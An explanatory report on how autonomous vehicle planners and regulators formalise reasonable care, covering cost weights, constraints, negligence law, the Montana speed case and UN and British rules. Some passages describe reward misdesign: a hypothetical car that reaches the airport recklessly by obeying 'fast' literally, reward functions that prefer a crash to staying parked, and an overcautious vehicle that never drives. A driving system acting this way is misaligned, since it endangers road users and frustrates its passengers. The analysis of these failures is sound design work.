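# Formalising Reasonable Care in the Objectives of Autonomous Vehicles

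## What must an autonomous vehicle be told, and why is "drive reasonably" hard to specify?

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, at least under stated conditions, without a human watching the road. The hardware and software that do the driving make up its automated driving system. On public streets the vehicle meets people whose movements nobody fully controls. Courts have long judged driving among such people by a loose test called reasonable care, which is roughly the care a sensible person would take in the same circumstances. A person can meet this test without being able to define it, but a computer program has to pick one path over another, so somebody must first decide what makes a path better. Engineers have tried to formalise reasonable care with numerical penalties, hard limits, ranked rules, safe-distance formulas, simulated careful drivers, formal logic and examples of human driving.

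### Three demands

People ask an autonomous vehicle to reach the destination, harm no one on the way, and do what its passenger meant. Any one of these would go wrong if it were the vehicle's only instruction.

A vehicle whose only task was to avoid harm would stay parked, because even a very careful trip carries some chance of a collision and staying parked carries almost none. Driving anywhere therefore means accepting some risk in order to arrive. How much risk to accept must be decided separately, because the word "safe" doesn't specify it.

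A vehicle whose only aim is to arrive quickly makes the opposite error. In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a passenger who asks an autonomous vehicle to get to the airport as fast as possible. The vehicle takes the request literally, and the passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". If the passenger protests that nobody wanted this, the vehicle can fairly answer that it did what the passenger asked. Tegmark concludes that people leave many of their preferences unstated because they consider them obvious.

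A vehicle that correctly inferred the passenger's unstated preferences would avoid making the passenger vomit, but it could still harm other people. Some passengers in a hurry do want the vehicle to ignore the speed limit, and it should not comply even when it has inferred their wishes perfectly. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles have interests that the passenger cannot waive. So do the people who live along the street, whom Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, count among the possible stakeholders.

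Working specifications split the three demands more finely. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software, has separate entries for avoiding collisions with vehicles, staying within the drivable area, keeping a clearance ahead and on each side, obeying the speed limit, keeping to the lane, keeping near its centre, and making progress to the goal. These requirements can conflict on an ordinary street. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts described compliance with traffic rules as a moral baseline, but also gave reasons for honouring a wish to arrive faster and for avoiding over-caution that disrupts traffic.

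### How a planner compares paths

The planner, the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's next path and speed, has to reconcile all this. It uses the road ahead, the signals, the obstacles and a prediction of what other road users will do to work out a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) puts the planning horizon at about ten seconds. A common design generates many candidate trajectories, rejects the unacceptable ones, scores the rest and sends the beginning of the best one to the steering, accelerator and brakes. It repeats the process a fraction of a second later with new sensor data. Some planners calculate a best trajectory directly, but they too need a criterion for what counts as best.

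The objective tells the planner which behaviour is better. It usually combines costs and constraints. A cost is a number that the planner tries to keep small, such as a measure of delay or harsh braking. A constraint is a limit that the planner may not cross, however much crossing it would reduce the costs.

An invented case shows the difference. A vehicle comes up behind a cyclist. It can follow for ten seconds until the road widens, or overtake now, leaving a gap of 1 metre where the engineers would like 1.5. Let the cost be the delay in seconds plus a weight *w* times the missing distance in metres. Following costs 10 and overtaking costs 0.5*w*, so the vehicle overtakes if *w* is 10, at a cost of 5, but follows if *w* is 30, because overtaking would then cost 15. If the engineers make 1.5 metres a constraint instead, the vehicle follows whatever the weight. The engineers' choices change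 what the vehicle does, even though the street is the same.

Researchers who train driving software by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, maximise rewards, while planning engineers minimise costs. Knox and colleagues explain that the two differ only by a minus sign. They write the score of one whole drive τ as *G*(τ), the sum of the rewards at each step, and the score of a driving policy π as the average over the drives it may produce, *J*(π) = E[*G*(τ)]. Because of this averaging, if a policy crashes on one trip in a thousand, only a thousandth of the crash penalty counts towards its score, so the penalty has to be very large for rare crashes to matter.

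Knox and colleagues tested whether published reward functions could rank two simple outcomes correctly. In one, a vehicle drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Anyone would prefer the second, but of the nine reward functions for which they could work out both scores, seven rated the crash higher. The functions came from academic papers, one of them about a racing video game, so they are not direct evidence about the vehicles that companies now run. They do show how easily competent people can write an objective that doesn't match what they want.

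Raising the crash penalty, the obvious repair, can again produce a vehicle that stays parked. Under a heavy penalty, a learning system that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should not drive, and then it never gathers the experience to improve. Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid this, for instance by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Omissions cause a different problem, because an objective gives no weight to whatever it leaves out. If it rewards progress and has no term for the passenger's comfort, the vehicle may accelerate and brake violently, which is a good part of what goes wrong in Tegmark's airport trip.

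### Reasonable care

Courts have long had to balance arrival against harm, and they do it without numerical weights. Negligence law holds people responsible for harm they cause by carelessness. Under California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The jurors have to decide how this imaginary person would have acted.

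For drivers there is a companion text, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025). It requires them to keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles and to control their speed and movement, and it applies to conduct that the state's Vehicle Code does not cover. Obeying every traffic rule is therefore no guarantee of having taken reasonable care. (British statute and UN regulations describe a comparable figure, a careful and competent driver.)

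The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, comes closest to a formula for reasonable care. As quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, its primary factors are how likely the conduct is to cause harm, how severe the harm might be, and how burdensome the precautions are. These factors resemble the outline of a cost function, but they have no units, and there is no set rate for trading a minute's delay against a small chance of a broken leg.

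### Rules, standards and a Montana highway

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a requirement to drive at a prudent speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas someone applying a standard decides afterwards what it required in the circumstances.

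American traffic law contains both standards and numerical rules. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that states borrow from, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions", and states also post numerical limits. In the 1990s Montana relied on the standard alone for much of its road network. The Montana Supreme Court considered a conviction under that standard in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). In March 1996 a patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new sports car at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry, almost empty rural road, and ticketed him. Two juries convicted him. On appeal the judges asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been reasonable there, and he replied, "I cannot give you a number". It depended on the conditions and on the judgement of whichever of the roughly 190 officers on the road was present.

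The court struck the speed provision down as too vague for a criminal offence. Part of its reasoning resembles an engineer's review of a specification. The statute listed factors to consider, including traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, road width and surface, and the view ahead, but gave them no weights or order of priority. The judges wrote that determining a reasonable speed would require calculating sight distances and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign. Montana returned to a numerical limit, and *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, in Deseret News, reported a top speed of 75 mph on the interstates.

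The Montana Supreme Court objected only to punishing drivers for speed alone without telling them what speed was illegal, and it left the offences of careless and reckless driving in place. A legal system can use vague terms when someone examines the driver's conduct as a whole.

### Open texture

Replacing every standard with rules for programmers to implement would still leave cases where it is unclear whether a rule applies. The best-known explanation is in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart's example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this property open texture, meaning that the definition of a word does not decide whether it applies to cases that nobody foresaw.

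Hart gave two reasons why more careful drafting cannot make a rule settle every case. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they have not foreseen. The lawmakers who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than the use of motor-cars, but had not considered whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in a toy car. The second reason is harder for engineers to address, because better sensors and more test miles reduce ignorance of fact but do not settle which aims should take priority.

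Legal theorists dispute how far the indeterminacy reaches. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits the 1958 debate in which Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of doubtful ones. Lon Fuller replied that the words of a rule by themselves never determine a result, even in the core. His counterexample was a working military truck that local patriots want to mount as a memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. Speed limits, which seem to have a very clear core, raise a similar question. D'Amato and colleagues ask whether an autonomous vehicle may exceed the limit if that is the only way to escape a side impact at an intersection.

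Hart thought the choice between a rule and a standard depends on the subject. Rules work where one feature nearly always outweighs the rest, or where any convention will do as long as everyone keeps it, such as which side of the road to drive on. His chief example of a standard was care in traffic, where neither is true. Stopping, looking and listening is normally a small burden, but it is a serious one when the passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. A fixed limit of 25 miles per hour is needlessly slow on an empty street at four in the morning and much too fast in fog among children. Lawmakers who write "reasonable" leave the question to somebody who can settle it better once the case has arisen, instead of settling it "in the dark", as Hart put it.

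The attorney general of Montana could say only that it depends, but a planner must send a definite steering angle and braking force to the wheels several times a second. D'Amato and colleagues therefore say that a "reasonable and prudent" following distance must become a numerical value that the vehicle can regulate. The value may vary with speed, weather or the kind of road user ahead, but then somebody has to choose the formula. A decision procedure may also take the place of a number. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of methods for planning against several possible futures, describes ethical trade-offs as ranking problems, with the preservation of life placed above traffic rules. The vehicle can also ask a remote human. A neural network that learned from examples may have no line of code for following distance, but it still produces a particular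 distance in each situation.

So the developer must now make the choice that Hart left to a court, and must make it before the event. Every vehicle running the same software then repeats the developer's judgement, whereas Montana's officers could disagree with each other. Judges and juries can still review that judgement afterwards. D'Amato and colleagues argue that they should hold programming decisions to the standard of reasonableness that applies to human conduct, but the developer would still have to guess what a jury would accept.

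### A van beside a school

An invented example combines these difficulties. A passenger late for a flight tells an autonomous vehicle, "Get me to the airport fast." A few streets later, a double-parked van blocks the lane beside a primary school. To get past, the vehicle must cross into the oncoming lane, and its sensors cannot detect what is behind the van.

A similar case occurred on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. A later preliminary account based on video, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), instead describes the child stepping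 out between cars queuing at a stop sign. It gives the vehicle's speed before braking as 17 miles per hour, in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The speed was therefore within the posted limit, but NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the vehicle had used "appropriate caution", which is a standard rather than a numerical limit.

The van scene raises these questions:

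- What did the passenger mean by "fast", and does the word permit anything that the vehicle would not have done anyway?
- Many traffic codes let a driver cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction. Is a van an obstruction if its driver may be back in a minute?
- How long should the vehicle wait before it tries to pass, and does the queue building up behind it count?
- At what speed may it pass a van that could be hiding a child, and does the answer change when school is out?
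- How much extra risk may it put on that child, or on an oncoming cyclist, to save the passenger five minutes?
- Careful human drivers would not all do the same thing here. Which of them should it resemble?
- If someone gets hurt, who decides whether the vehicle drove reasonably, and do they judge the manoeuvre or the figures that engineers chose years before?

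## What standard of care do law and regulators set?

Most legal texts written for autonomous vehicles define the required care by comparison with a human driver. They differ in which human driver they use, what the manufacturer has to prove, and who judges the proof.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems under different treaties (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada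 and China. It does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into domestic law.

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Early reports disagreed about when the new rules would take effect. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA, expected late 2026 or early 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month. The one-month figure fits the Global Technical Regulation better, and Sandhu and colleagues apply it to that text. But according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the WP.29 vote only establishes a Global Technical Regulation. Each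 signatory then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, or explains in writing why it cannot.

Regulation No. 185, as quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), requires "as a general concept" that the system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case rather than meet a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

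Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists claims, arguments and evidence as the parts of a safety case. For the double-parked van beside the school, the claim might be that the vehicle passes parked vans without unreasonable risk to anyone hidden behind them. The argument might be that it slows until it can stop within the distance it can see. The evidence might include simulations of children stepping out at various moments, track tests with a dummy, and records from real streets. An assessor could object that rain shortens the distance the vehicle can see, or that the simulated children were more cautious than real ones. The assessor would still need some idea of how much risk is unreasonable.

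Manufacturers must also maintain an audited safety management system and report how their vehicles perform after release. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on these duties and the safety case than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The remark is in the session reports collected in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

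So how does a manufacturer show that its vehicle matches a competent and careful driver? An earlier UN rule raised the same difficulty by forbidding collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) points out that the rule came without a strict metric, so manufacturers had to make a convincing argument and support it with numbers. How many collisions a competent human would prevent is still a research question. (UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, offers simulated drivers for some of these cases.)

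Proposed guidance for the new regulations lets manufacturers choose their method. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, taking national differences into account. It could compare its system with a reference driver, check it against a list of behaviours, or combine the two, with no approach presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore present the same authority with different benchmarks for a careful driver. The guidance will probably arrive some weeks after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect, because GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

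### Unreasonable risk as a legal test

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and autonomous vehicle developers in the United States, supported the Global Technical Regulation but objected that the draft neither defines the human baseline it uses as a benchmark nor explains how to verify that a vehicle has reached it. It also objected to a clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance argued that no driver can promise this, because other people behave unpredictably, objects block the sensors, and vehicles take time to stop. It asked regulators to base such provisions on the absence of unreasonable risk.

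An unreasonable-risk test would allow for unavoidable collisions, which an absolute ban does not. It would do less to address the Alliance's complaint about measurement, because UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles define unreasonable risk as overall risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Under this definition, a manufacturer that replaced the human benchmark with the risk test would still be comparing its vehicles with human drivers.

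The engineering society SAE tried to be more specific in a proposal on reporting problems after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal would have manufacturers analyse how often a performance problem occurs and how severe it is, within the conditions for which they designed the vehicle. The problem would count as an unreasonable risk to safety if the analysis showed an unreasonable risk. The proposal therefore specifies what to measure but sets no threshold. It also omits the Restatement's third factor, the burden of taking precautions, which is needed to judge whether a risk was worth removing.

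### Travelling "safely" and "legally" in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definitions. A vehicle travels "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Neither definition requires perfection, so an occasional infraction need not disqualify a vehicle if the risk of one is low enough.

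What counts as acceptable depends partly on a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Act requires the Secretary of State to publish. The Statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer with them than without them. British courts were already familiar with the phrase "careful and competent", because the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver.

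Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had consulted on three candidate standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a collision through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of an autonomous vehicle and is hit. Under the competent-and-careful standard, the vehicle is judged by whether a good driver would have seen the swerve coming. Under the fault standard, the collision is a failure only if the vehicle was to blame. Under the average-driver standard, the collision counts towards a total, and the vehicle can pass if that total is low enough. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted autonomous vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on the rest, so the Commissions recommended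 leaving the choice to the Secretary of State.

The Department for Transport published a draft Statement in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The draft adopts the competent-and-careful standard. The Department regards this as stricter than average driving, because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or tired. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered the standard too low for machines that never get tired. The Act would have allowed a higher one, but the Department replied that nobody had defined it, since respondents who described better-than-careful driving mostly listed the same behaviours as for careful driving. The Department also feared that going beyond the UN benchmark would delay deployment and the expected safety gains.

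Under the draft's ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
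8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The list does not weight or rank its principles, and the Montana Supreme Court criticised that state's speed law for the same omission. No principle directly requires the vehicle to make progress. A vehicle that waited behind the double-parked van until the end of the school day would satisfy most of them, though other drivers might find its behaviour unpredictable. One respondent, however, warned that an over-cautious vehicle may provoke nearby human drivers to drive aggressively.

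### Why the British draft describes behaviours

The draft describes behaviour because people describe good driving that way. The Department commissioned six workshops in three places, where participants talked readily about anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, but seldom about crash rates. They gave the careful and competent benchmark moderate support, and stronger support once they understood that it was higher than the average. They also often found the phrase "somewhat ambiguous" and thought people might not understand it without explanation. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

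Testing authorities have had similar ideas. The British agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to turn its examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for autonomous vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering holding automated lane-keeping systems to the standard of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. That standard still relies on the examiners' judgement, but it identifies people whose driving an assessor could watch.

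The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or a level of safety similar to that of the safest few per cent of drivers, but gave several reasons against one. Proving that a vehicle had met the target would take a great deal of driving, and Britain has no large fleet to do it. A fair local comparison would be hard to make because collision risk varies by type of road and some police forces' records are unreliable. The minister must also decide on authorisation before the vehicles have driven enough to produce collision figures.

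These are good reasons not to make a number the condition of entry. But the Department also expects that if each vehicle shows careful and competent behaviour, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That does not necessarily follow, because a vehicle can drive faultlessly throughout an examination and still mishandle a rare event that the examination did not include. As a check, the Act requires the Secretary of State to monitor the fleet and report on it every year. ITS UK, an association for transport technology, backs the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

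### Undefined and contradictory terms

Nolte and colleagues reviewed how UN Regulation 157 and the EU, German and British rules use "safety" and "risk", and found that none of the texts defines either word. Engineers usually define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and safety as the absence of unacceptable risk. In ordinary speech and some legal writing, "safe" can mean free of any danger. No vehicle that moves through traffic can meet that standard, but a manufacturer can work towards keeping the risk acceptable.

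The UN and EU texts and the British Act consistently use the relative meaning. The reviewers judged the Act the most consistent of the group, though rather general. The German implementing regulation uses both meanings. Under one paragraph, operating autonomous vehicles must not endanger life and limb or impair road safety or traffic flow. Read literally, this would keep every autonomous vehicle off the road. Under another, a vehicle must only not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. The regulation also implies two different targets, safety on a par with ordinary traffic in one passage and greater safety than human-driven vehicles provide in another.

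Even the regulation's precise provisions have problems. At intersections, it requires a time to collision of more than three seconds, meaning that two road users would take more than three seconds to collide if both kept their present speed and course. A manufacturer may deviate from this after a state-of-the-art safety evaluation, and the regulation accepts compliance with the industry standard ISO 26262 as proof of one. But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics. A vehicle whose electronics work properly can still pull out too close to an oncoming car, and a different standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of failure. Compliance with ISO 26262 therefore would not show that the shorter gap was safe.

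German law also requires the vehicle to be capable of obeying the traffic rules, so under a strict reading a manufacturer could lose its permit after one infraction. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the first section of the German road traffic code might avoid this, because it sets a general duty of care and consideration that leaves human drivers room for judgement. But courts often decide only afterwards whether that section applied, which gives designers little guidance in advance. The reviewers want regulators to define both words and to encourage developers to record their reasons for each trade-off between safety, mobility and the other things people want from a vehicle.

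### China and the United States

China's rules take effect on 1 July 2027. They cover both robotaxis and vehicles that need a human to take over, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology requires manufacturers to ensure that their systems can match the safety of human drivers, to provide an override that switches the system off, and to tell buyers about the system's limitations. A system that relies on a backup driver must monitor whether that person is ready to take over. In its announcement, the ministry compares the systems with "human drivers" in general, which could mean average drivers or careful ones. China's delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation with more detailed provisions.

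In the United States, federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable because manufacturers certify their own compliance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation concludes that a phrase like "competent and careful" does not fit such a system. It concludes the same about a general duty to obey traffic law, because states and localities write those laws and often leave room for discretion. Vague standards of conduct, such as California's "reasonably careful person", are found mostly in state negligence law. That standard applies to people, so when nobody is driving, an injured person has to find another defendant or another legal theory.

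### Negligence or product liability

In 2023 the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen proposed treating the automated driving system as a "computer driver" with the duty of care of a reasonable human driver. If it breached that duty, the manufacturer would be liable. For each crash, a court would first establish that the vehicle caused the harm, then ask what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done to reduce the risk in that situation. If the vehicle did as much, the manufacturer would owe nothing for the way it drove. After the Santa Monica collision, for example, the court would ask whether an attentive driver would have been going slower than 17 miles per hour past a school at drop-off time.

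The proposal responds to the practice of measuring safety by crash totals. Koopman and Widen accept that totals can show in the long run whether autonomous vehicles were a good idea, but consider them weak support for deciding whether to deploy a vehicle now. They also worry about who bears the remaining harm, since a fleet could reduce total injuries while injuring more pedestrians. The threat of liability for each negligent manoeuvre would give developers a reason to keep improving their vehicles even after the totals looked good.

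The rival view is that autonomous vehicles are products and should be governed by product liability. In American law, the injured person must generally prove a defect. For design defects, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Supporters can argue that a computer is never careless in the way a person is. It carries out a design shared by every vehicle in the fleet, so a court should consider all of that design's effects. For example, an update that makes vehicles brake earlier for pedestrians might prevent a hundred injuries but cause two rear-end collisions that a human driver would have avoided. A court that considered only those two collisions might condemn a worthwhile update.

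Koopman and Widen favour negligence partly for practical reasons. Proving a design defect may require experts to study the software, which few people can afford for a claim over a dented door or a broken wrist. Under a duty of care, the jury considers what the vehicle did on the road, much as it would with a human driver. A good overall record would not excuse the two rear-end collisions under the proposal, just as it does not excuse human drivers under negligence law. Someone who has driven safely for thirty years is still liable for a crash caused by running a red light. The manufacturer can still release the update and treat the compensation as part of its cost.

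Defenders of product liability can reply that courts sometimes infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, without requiring the claimant to find the fault in the design, and that the driving data these vehicles record should make such claims easier. They can also argue that the human benchmark may be too low. If a vehicle's sensors could have detected a child in the dark where no human would have seen anything, a reasonable-driver test would not hold the manufacturer liable, but a claimant could still challenge the design for failing to use what the sensors could detect. On this point the two approaches are compatible, because a duty of care for the computer driver does not require abolishing product claims.

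A manufacturer can face either kind of claim, and could lose, even after an authority has approved its vehicle. The authority judges a safety case before the vehicle goes on sale, using simulations and test results. A jury decides a claim about one injured person, with a recording of the last few seconds before the injury.

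## How can reaching the destination and staying safe be combined in one objective?

An autonomous vehicle behind a double-parked van has to choose between waiting and overtaking. Suppose that the van will leave in 60 seconds and that the vehicle's planner assigns a penalty of one unit to each second of waiting. Overtaking avoids the delay but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Real planners can only estimate such figures, and a collision could mean anything from a broken mirror to a dead child. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, the vehicle's choice would depend on how its engineers had combined delay and risk. They can add the two with weights, set a limit on the risk, or rank safety above progress.

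### A weighted sum

Weights are the most common way to set priorities, according to Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. A typical weighted sum comes from Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, whose path planner minimises

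*J* = *w*₁ · length + *w*₂ · smoothness + *w*₃ · obstacle clearance + *w*₄ · traffic rules,

where each term is a cost.

Behind the van, only delay and collision risk matter. If *C* is the penalty for a collision, waiting has a penalty of 60 and overtaking has an expected penalty of *C*/1,000,000, so the planner overtakes only if *C* is below 60 million. If *C* is 50 million, the expected penalty for overtaking is 50 and the vehicle overtakes. If *C* is 100 million, the expected penalty is 100 and the vehicle waits, though it would still overtake a van it expected to stay for more than 100 seconds.

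One unit is a second of delay, so 60 million units are nearly two years of waiting, or $300,000 if a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour. At that rate, engineers who set *C* at 50 million have implicitly priced a collision at $250,000. Knox and colleagues propose designing rewards in a currency from the start, which would at least make the price visible, though the price still wouldn't account for who gets hurt.

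A sensible value of *C* does not guarantee sensible behaviour. If the true risk is one in 100,000 and the planner estimates one in a million, the vehicle takes ten times the risk that its engineers meant to allow. The planning horizon matters too. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead and ignores what comes later counts at most ten units of delay, so at an estimated risk of one in a million it overtakes only if *C* is below 10 million. Short horizons can also lead a vehicle into trouble. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a vehicle that obeys every rule within its horizon while overtaking a long truck, then reaches a no-overtaking sign with no room to return to its lane.

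Halder and colleagues add that good weights vary greatly from one scenario to another, that people easily misinterpret them, and that costs in different units often need rescaling first. Some compromises are out of reach for any weights. Imagine three ways past an obstacle:

- 10 seconds of delay and no time in the oncoming lane;
- no delay and 10 seconds in the oncoming lane;
- 6 seconds of each.

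If each second in the oncoming lane adds *w* to a path's total, the slow path totals 10, the fast path 10*w* and the compromise 6 + 6*w*. The compromise has a lower total than the slow path only if *w* is below two thirds, and a lower total than the fast path only if *w* is above one and a half. No value of *w* does both, so the planner never chooses the compromise, although a careful driver might.

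### Faults in published reward functions

In 2021 Knox and colleagues did the van calculation in reverse. They took reward functions from published research and worked out what crash rate each would tolerate. They looked for the probability *p* of a successful trip at which driving scores the same as staying parked:

*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash).

They converted *p* into kilometres per collision and compared the results with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a vehicle would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The figure for the teenager is a rough estimate, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, all nine functions would still allow more frequent crashes than the teenager's.

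The researchers had seldom chosen these weights deliberately. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the vehicle drove acceptably. A weight chosen this way may suit the roads and learning algorithm used in testing but fail with others.

The reward functions in 13 of 19 papers also rewarded how a vehicle drove instead of the results. For example, they gave rewards for keeping near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Such rewards can speed up learning, but Knox and colleagues recommend keeping them separate from the true objective.

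Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that developers paid too little attention to reward design, and made the same criticism of the cost functions in conventional planners. Weighted scores also remain common in testing. *ScenicRules* lists CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM among the driving-software benchmarks that merge collisions, progress and comfort into one number. Much of the newer work tries to make the priorities explicit through limits or rankings.

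### Hard constraints with a cost inside them

Suryana and colleagues also put hard constraints around the cost that their vehicle minimises. They write the problem as

minimise Σ *J*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ), subject to *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ), *x*ₜ ∈ *X*safe, *u*ₜ ∈ *U* and *R*ₛ(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ) ≥ τₛ for every *s*.

Here *x*ₜ is the vehicle's position, speed and heading at time *t*, and *u*ₜ is its acceleration and steering. The function *f* describes how the vehicle moves, *X*safe contains the states that avoid collisions and other hazards, and *U* contains the controls the vehicle can carry out. In the last condition, which is less usual, *R*ₛ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the driving suits stakeholder *s*, and τₛ is the lowest acceptable score.

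Suryana and colleagues test the idea on a vehicle stuck behind a cyclist, with a policymaker, the cyclist and the vehicle's occupant as stakeholders. The policymaker's score is 1 while the vehicle keeps to its own side of the road and falls exponentially as the vehicle moves further over the centre line. With their scaling constant and distances in metres, a vehicle one metre over the line scores about 0.82. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore let the vehicle cross by about 1.1 metres, which few people could tell from the threshold alone.

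For the van, the engineers might limit the collision risk of each manoeuvre. With a limit of one in ten million, the vehicle waits for as long as the van stays, whereas with a limit of one in 100,000, it overtakes even to save a single second, unless the objective it minimises within that limit also includes risk. In effect, the limit gives risk no weight up to a threshold and infinite weight beyond it, so the engineers still have to justify the threshold.

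Constraints can also remove whole manoeuvres. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the scene and, in a no-passing zone, disables lane changes for overtaking. An inspector can easily check such a filter. But if the van were in that zone, the vehicle would wait until somebody moved the van, unless the programmers had included the law's exception for obstructions.

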